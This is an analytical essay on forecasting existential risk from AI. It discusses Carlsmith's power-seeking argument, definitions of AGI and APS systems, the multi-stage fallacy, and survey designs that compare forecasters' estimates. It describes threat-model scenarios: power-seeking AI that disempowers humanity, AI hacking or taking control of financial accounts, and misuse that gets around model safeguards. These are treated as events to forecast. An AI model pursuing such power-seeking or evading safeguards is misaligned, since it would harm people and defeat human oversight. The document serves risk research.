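Later forecasts of AGI can't show which figure was more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a median year of 2047. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, 23 years earlier than the Good Judgment panel reached the same figure. Progress since 2022 probably explains part of the difference. But the institute's definition is also less strict about physical work and cost, so even forecasters whose views hadn't changed should have given an earlier date.

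### How the timeline share changes sign

Carlsmith put the total at 5% and the panel at 1%. Both totals cover only catastrophes in which all six premises hold, so there is no risk outside the event to complicate the formula. This is the timeline share with the panel's answer about APS systems:

ln(65% ÷ 80%) ÷ ln(5% ÷ 1%) = −13%

The difference in timelines narrows the gap between the panel's total risk estimate and Carlsmith's, because the panel thought APS systems more likely than he did. The panel put the risk, conditional on APS systems being built, at 1.25%, about a sixth of his 7.7%. If the panel adopted his timelines, its total would fall from 1% to about 0.8%.

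Someone who assumed that both sides were forecasting "AGI" might use the panel's 40% instead:

ln(65% ÷ 40%) ÷ ln(5% ÷ 1%) = +30%

Now doubt about timelines seems to explain nearly a third of the superforecasters' optimism, and their conditional risk rises to 2.5%, a third of Carlsmith's. As in the example of Lena and Hugo, you can't detect the mistake from the arithmetic, because 40% times 2.5% and 80% times 1.25% both equal 1%.

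With the APS forecast, the share of the gap explained by timelines is negative whichever of the panel's totals one uses. Using its product of 0.2% instead of its direct estimate of 1%, the share is −6%, whereas mistakenly using the AGI forecast gives +15%. In September 2022 the panel's median for APS systems was 67.5%, so close to Carlsmith's 65% that timelines explained almost none of the gap.

This doesn't show that the panel was less sceptical than Carlsmith about every kind of advanced AI. A proper timeline share for AGI would need his own probability of AGI in Good Judgment's sense, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* doesn't give. If it had been 50%, the panel would have been more sceptical than Carlsmith about AGI, despite being less sceptical about APS systems.

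### One definition, many readings

The 21 superforecasters who answered separately gave the first premise probabilities from 5% to 91.5%. The seven who gave it 35% or less all put the total risk at 0.5% or lower. Of the nine who gave it 80% or more, three put the total risk between 7.7% and 15%, five put it below 1%, and one answered "20% or around 0%". So the forecasters most doubtful about APS systems all gave low risk estimates, as did many of those most confident in them.

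Some of the spread reflects different readings of the definition. One of the AI experts gave two sets of answers, for two meanings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two sets because they were distorting the median, and the 91.5% is one of those averages. The averaged numbers may fit neither meaning. This forecaster's averaged probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.005%, while the averaged total is 0.1%.

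Specialists who reviewed the report before the superforecasters also read "APS" differently. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, gave the first premise 30% in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He summarised it as the claim that people will be able to fully automate some large and important domains, so that designing and producing new technology, for example, might need no human labour. He pointed out that no individual does "engineering" in this sense. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station together, so a system that automated such work could be a loose network of separate models. Garfinkel suggested that the definition might exclude such networks, which Carlsmith's includes.

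The two also disagreed about what counts as planning. Garfinkel used the word for a process in which a system runs an internal simulation to improve its behaviour, and he doubted that a simple neural network with fixed weights could do this. Carlsmith answered that they had different concepts in mind. He counts a fixed network as planning if it predicts the results of several actions and then picks one. Such a network could therefore meet Carlsmith's definition and fail Garfinkel's, even if both agreed about everything it could do.

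Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), who answered the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave the premise 25%. He expected APS systems to arrive in a world already full of "human-level language models" and very capable narrow AI, which people could use to defend themselves. This makes APS systems more advanced than human-level language models. Carlsmith replied that generality isn't strictly part of the definition, so a system that was superhuman at hacking and little else could qualify if it also planned and understood power. Aschenbrenner may therefore have been forecasting a later event than the one in the premise.

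He put the total risk at 0.5% and Garfinkel at 0.4%. Compared with Carlsmith's 5%, their timeline shares are 41% and 31%. Both seem partly sceptical about timelines, but some of that apparent doubt is a difference in definition if they set a higher bar for APS systems than Carlsmith did.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute openly replaced the definition of APS systems with his own, one that requires "long and deep cognitive chains", enough to reach what he calls the "Scary Stuff", such as designing lethal nanomachines. He gave an 85% probability that such systems would exist by 2070. Carlsmith described Soares's definition as a "pretty demanding conception of AGI", so Soares's probability for APS systems in the original sense should if anything be higher.

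Soares put the total at 77%. Comparing his 85% with Carlsmith's 65% gives a timeline share of 10%. If Carlsmith had given, say, 30% to Soares's more demanding event, the share would have been 38%. Soares noticed a related effect, writing that because he was picturing scarier systems, some of his disagreement with Carlsmith might have moved from whether deployed systems would cause a catastrophe to whether anyone would deploy them.

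*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, and calls the probability that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2070 "less ambiguous". If so, the reviewers' estimates of this probability are easier to compare than their timeline probabilities.

### Does a long chain lower the answer?

Soares also objected to the use of a chain of premises. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so six steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that it reflected the method more than the evidence. This suspected error is called the multi-stage fallacy.

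Soares's remedy is to let the later probabilities become extreme. If the first few premises are true, whatever made them true will probably make the rest true as well. For instance, if people build dangerous systems because they are careless, they are also likely to respond badly to the first accidents. Soares's six answers were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. A three-premise version gave him 77%, and he took the difference as a sign that he too had fallen for the fallacy.

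He added that the argument for survival can also be a chain of conditions. Perhaps humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%, even though each figure sounds moderate.

The forecaster Eli Lifland had a similar complaint. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular set of systems will disempower humanity. Lifland would rather ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems. That state is harder to reach when many companies and governments can build them, so very high probabilities of failure may be right even though they feel overconfident. The probabilities he gave his own premises multiplied to 30%. He gave the first premise 65%, as Carlsmith did, so timelines account for none of the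 sixfold difference between their estimates.

Carlsmith had foreseen part of the objection. His appendix gives a three-premise version of the argument, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the longer version avoids the fallacy, because he chose the figures to be consistent with that version. His main reply to Soares was that some arguments do need many things to go right. For example, the chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery, is tiny, and treating it as a single step would hide the reason. Carlsmith thought that three premises was close to the minimum for this subject. He agreed that the premises might be more strongly correlated than his figures allowed, and was considering revising the fifth.

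He replied to Lifland that asking whether the world reaches a good state involves too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. But he accepted that safety requires a state in which no one deploys systems that disempower humanity.

Both sides have a point, as they did in the dispute over the ten steps to AGI by 2043. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid, but forecasters find it hard to allow fully for the earlier steps when estimating the later ones. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* alleges the same fallacy against a more recent optimist, who divided the argument for catastrophe into five stages.

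Good Judgment's survey included a question on whether forecasters' direct estimates differed from the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. In May 2023 the panel's direct estimate was 1%, while its medians for the premises multiplied to 0.2%, as the objection predicts. In September 2022 the direct estimate was 0.3%, lower than the product of 0.9%. The product of the medians can differ from the median of forecasters' individual products, so neither comparison is a good test of the objection.

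More than half of the 21 forecasters gave a total that closely matches the product of their probabilities for the individual premises, so they had probably just multiplied. A few had not, and for at least two of them, multiplying gives a far lower figure than their overall judgment. One gave probabilities for the six premises that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%, and the other gave probabilities that multiply to 0.007% but a total of 5%.

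If the objection is right, it applies mainly to the conditional risk, because the panel could estimate the first premise without assuming any earlier events. Correcting for the fallacy would raise the panel's estimate of the danger from APS systems but would not change its 80% estimate for their arrival.

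## How can forecasts be restated so that both parts concern the same event?

Good Judgment's panel gave a timeline probability for APS systems and a conditional risk for AGI. To join the two, a reader needs one more number, the probability that AGI arrives given that APS systems do. This is a bridging probability. If one event, E2, can't happen without another, E1, the risk given E1 is

P(C|E1) = P(E2|E1) × P(C|E2) + P(not E2|E1) × P(C|E1 and not E2)

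The first product covers futures in which both events happen, and the second covers futures in which only E1 does.

### Converting the panel's answers

The panel gave an 80% probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and a 40% probability of AGI by then. If AGI can't exist unless APS systems are feasible, the bridging probability, which is the probability of AGI given feasible APS systems, is 40% / 80%, or 50%. The panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2200 at 6% given AGI. AGI therefore contributes 50% × 6%, or 3 percentage points, to the risk given feasible APS systems.

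The 3% is a minimum, because it leaves out futures in which APS systems are feasible by 2070 but AGI hasn't arrived. If the risk in those futures is 2%, the total is 4%. If they are just as dangerous as futures with AGI, the total is 6%.

The panel's direct estimate of 1% for all six premises implies a risk of only 1.25% given APS systems, less than half of the 3%. But the 1.25% covers the period to 2070, while the 3% covers the period to 2200. If all the catastrophes behind the panel's 1% happen in futures with AGI, the risk given AGI is 2.5% by 2070, which leaves 3.5 percentage points of the 6% for the next 130 years. This is plausible because AGI built in 2060, for example, would have only ten years to cause a catastrophe before the earlier deadline. In the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters tripled their estimate of the risk given AGI when the deadline moved from 2100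 to 2200. The later deadline could therefore explain the whole difference, although the 6% may also cover some kinds of catastrophe that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

After the conversion, both figures concern the same event, but they still cover different periods. The 3% is the risk by 2200, while Carlsmith's 7.7% is the risk by 2070.

The 50% is also uncertain, because it comes from dividing one median by another rather than from asking the forecasters directly. A bridging probability of 30% would lower the minimum to 1.8%, and one of 70% would raise it to 4.2%.

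Converting in the other direction, from the broader event to the narrower one, requires knowing what share of the catastrophes involve the narrower event. Suppose Carlsmith thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2070 if APS systems were feasible by then. If all the catastrophes behind his 7.7% estimate involved AGI, his risk given AGI would be 15.4%. If only half of them did, it would be 7.7%.

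When neither event requires the other, the first product must use the risk given both events, which may be quite different from the risk given E2 alone. For example, the risk given growth above 15% also covers booms caused by cheap energy, which are poor evidence of the danger when powerful AI causes the boom.

### Asking each person about several events

Asking forecasters for the missing numbers is better than guessing them. A survey could ask each person for the total risk and, for each of two or three events, the probability of the event, the risk if it happens, and the risk if it doesn't. The partition rule then gives a total risk from each event's numbers, and all the totals should match.

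Suppose Mira puts the total risk by 2100 at 1% and also gives these answers:

| Event by 2100 | Probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Total implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every job | 50% | 4% | 0.5% | 2.25% |
| Machines have replaced nearly all workers | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

The first row doesn't fit her total. She could lower the 4% to 1.5%, which would make all her answers consistent and imply that machines that can do every job add no danger until they replace people. Or, if she thinks these machines are dangerous even when people keep their jobs, she could keep the 4%, raise her total to 2.25%, and raise her risk without mass replacement from 0.5% to about 2.1%. An interviewer who pointed out the mismatch would learn which she believes, but a survey that asked about only one event would not have revealed it.

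Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used most of this design for economic questions. They asked each respondent for an overall forecast of variables such as growth, for forecasts under three scenarios of AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. A researcher can use these answers to calculate what each person would forecast if they held somebody else's view of AI progress. No survey of AI catastrophe discussed so far has asked for the full set of answers under several definitions of advanced AI.

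Answers that pass a coherence check can still all be wrong, and a careful respondent can make them consistent by doing the arithmetic without thinking any harder about AI. The checks also make a survey longer, and the tournament's participants were already tired.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suspects that imprecise terms cause some of the disagreement about AI risk, and proposes that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Two people who both say 25% might differ on these questions. One might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't be one, while the other is only 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain that there won't be one, and ignorant about the rest. I expect the second person's estimate to move much further when new evidence comes in. But Lohn's method replaces one subjective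 number with three, and the forecasters would still have to agree on what they were certain or ignorant about.

### Choosing an event closer to the danger

Forecasters could also predict the date of an event more closely tied to catastrophe than AGI is, such as Kokotajlo's point of no return. Zach Stein-Perlman compared the usual candidate events and called the choice among them messy. He finds AGI too vague and points out that AI's capability matters rather than its generality. He expects HLMI to come after the developments that people should be watching.

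His objection to the term "transformative AI" is about timing. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have taken ten years to transform the world if progress had stopped there, and the AI of 2026 would take one. The 2026 systems bring about the transformation, but the 2025 systems were already capable of it, so it is unclear which counts as transformative. The answer also depends on how the world responds to the AI.

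Stein-Perlman wants an event that is useful to know about, easy to forecast, simple, and perhaps determined only by the AI's properties. The point of no return is useful to know about but does poorly on the other criteria. A forecaster must forecast narrower events first to estimate when it will come.

The point of no return would also be very hard to judge. A panel could try out AI systems and vote on whether AGI exists, but to vote on whether that point had passed, it would have to know whether future efforts to reduce the risk would fail. Someone who thinks AI is harmless would vote no however capable it became, so the vote would measure the disagreement that the split was meant to explain.

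Stein-Perlman's advice for survey writers is easier to follow. They should tell respondents whether to assume that no catastrophe happens first, whether to estimate when transformative AI becomes feasible or when it actually arrives, and whether to assume that safety worries won't slow progress. They should also tell respondents whether to give their own impression or a view that takes other people's opinions into account.

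In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) made a practical compromise by using warning signs that are both dangerous and checkable. They interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI worth more than $5 million because it has sought power, for instance by hacking or taking control of financial accounts. Another lists ways AI systems might take away people's rights by 2030, such as stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

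Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their probability of extinction. Each question's score was the expected size of that change, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffective response scored 6.3%, and the one about disabling a power-seeking AI scored 1.6%. The question about human–machine intelligence parity, which is much closer to the usual idea of AGI, scored 0.14%.

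Eight people is a very small sample, and a question can score badly just because everyone is already confident of the answer. Still, the low score for parity suggests that these superforecasters didn't expect news about its arrival to change their minds much. Warning signs have the drawback of coming late. A forecaster who waits for AI to kill large numbers of people will learn a lot about the danger but have little time to use that knowledge.

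### Describing what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the 2026 forecasts of AGI, often avoids the term and describes capabilities instead. It uses three scenarios for the end of 2030, which the study of economic effects also used:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
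- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days.

The scenarios concern capability, not adoption, and AI has to do the work about as cheaply and reliably as people.

In its 2026 survey of major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. These are the median expert's answers:

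| Scenario to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress by 2030, and five times as high by the later dates, when AI has had time to catch up after a slow start. Every forecaster was given the same description of each scenario, so readers don't have to guess which definition of AGI the forecasters had in mind. But the table has no row for moderate progress, so the figures can't be combined into a total risk.

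In November 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the descriptions, arguing that the slow scenario was already very ambitious, close to AGI, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. One of the researchers replied that the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

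That reply works for a question about which scenario is the best match, but less well for the conditional risk, because someone told to assume slow progress may picture the world described, with its robots that unload dishwashers, rather than one in which AI has stalled. The objection is now weaker, at least for mathematics. In the full slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult research problems, but VentureBeat reported that AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

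The critic's other objection was stronger. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. A forecaster who is sure that 40% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" should answer 40% for "rapid", while giving it almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute accepted the point and corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 23% as a timeline probability and multiply it by the 10% risk given rapid progress, even though both numbers refer to the same description. The institute's later question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

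People may interpret even a precise description differently. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, ran a small pilot with the institute in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters considered a threefold acceleration of AI progress. To meet the definition, "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, would have to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts generally took this to mean that AGI had arrived, but superforecasters were split.

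The two groups gave the acceleration median probabilities of 20% and 8%. When told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, they nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But they still disagreed about what would happen if the acceleration occurred. The experts' medians were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups' estimates rose by similar proportions when they assumed the acceleration, and the gap didn't close. METR calls the results only suggestive because of the sample size. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the groups had different kinds of AI in mind.

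In the larger economic study, Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, rather than different rates of AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, economists forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, far below the 15% that some surveys use to define transformative AI.

The study asked about growth, jobs and inequality, so this doesn't show that doubts about timelines matter little for catastrophe. The scenarios also leave out adoption, so a disagreement about how quickly companies will use AI counts as a disagreement about AI's effects. If the scenarios had described AI in wide use, some of that disagreement would have counted as disagreement about timelines, as it did for Lena and Hugo.

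### Checking what people say when the event happens

A conditional risk estimate is also a prediction about the forecaster's future opinion. Lena puts the risk at 0.4%, but at 10% if machines replace nearly all workers. If that happens, her estimate should rise to 10% unless she has learned something else that reassures her. If she still says 0.4% and can't give a new reason, doubt about timelines did not keep her original estimate low. The arrival of AI that can do most office work would not be a useful test, because it should raise her estimate only to 0.44%.

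No published study seems to have run this test for AI catastrophe by asking the same people to estimate the risk conditional on an event before it happens, and then to estimate the risk again afterward. There is some evidence on parts of the test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy check of the 2022 tournament shows that AI often arrived at milestones sooner than forecasters expected. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

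| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters overestimated direct air capture, expecting it to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, when it removed 0.01 million. This supports the charge that they underestimated AI in particular rather than technology in general. It can't show whether their risk estimates should have risen, because nobody had asked them how likely extinction would be if an AI won a gold medal in mathematics.

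The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration answered a question of this kind, about AI solving a famous mathematical problem, and said that such a result would not make them more worried. If the Riemann proof that VentureBeat reported has left them no more worried, that is consistent with their answer.

The panel's spring 2026 survey comes closer to a before-and-after test, because the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier. Respondents rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups therefore shrank by more than half.

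But the question was about impact, not danger. In the same survey, about 70% of superforecasters, the group that had raised its expectations most, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. This would make sense if superforecasters mostly doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, although a person can expect AI to be good overall and still see a real chance of catastrophe.

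Biology offers the best opportunity for an arrival test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

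The experts' medians are consistent with thinking that AI was unlikely to reach the score by early 2026. The 1.5% estimate assumed that it would, so anyone who gave that result more than a 20% chance would need a total risk above 0.3%, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Now that AI has reached the score, an expert whose answers matched the medians should put the risk at about 1.5%, if nothing else has changed.

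An expert who still gave a low estimate today, though, might simply believe that protections had improved. The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the risk there at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if AI companies prevented people from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A follow-up survey would therefore have to cover protections too, but no one seems to have surveyed these experts again.

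The test also needs an event that the forecaster considers important. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a human benchmark for forecasting by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Many who gave early dates argued that beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much. Researchers test several AI systems every two weeks against a fixed human score from 2024, so a system could eventually pass by luck. This argument is sensible, although Good Judgment has an interest in it because it sells human forecasts. When AI passes the benchmark, those superforecasters will have no reason to change their views about anything else.

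Epoch AI makes a similar point about timelines. People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but someone who doesn't think benchmarks measure progress towards HLMI very well can expect excellent scores and still have long timelines. High scores would not be evidence against that person's timelines.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would. The tournament's question about Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030 will resolve then too, and both groups thought a yes very unlikely. However, the tournament's follow-up survey asked for the risk given a different kind of AGI, so the forecasters never said how far a yes would raise their estimates.
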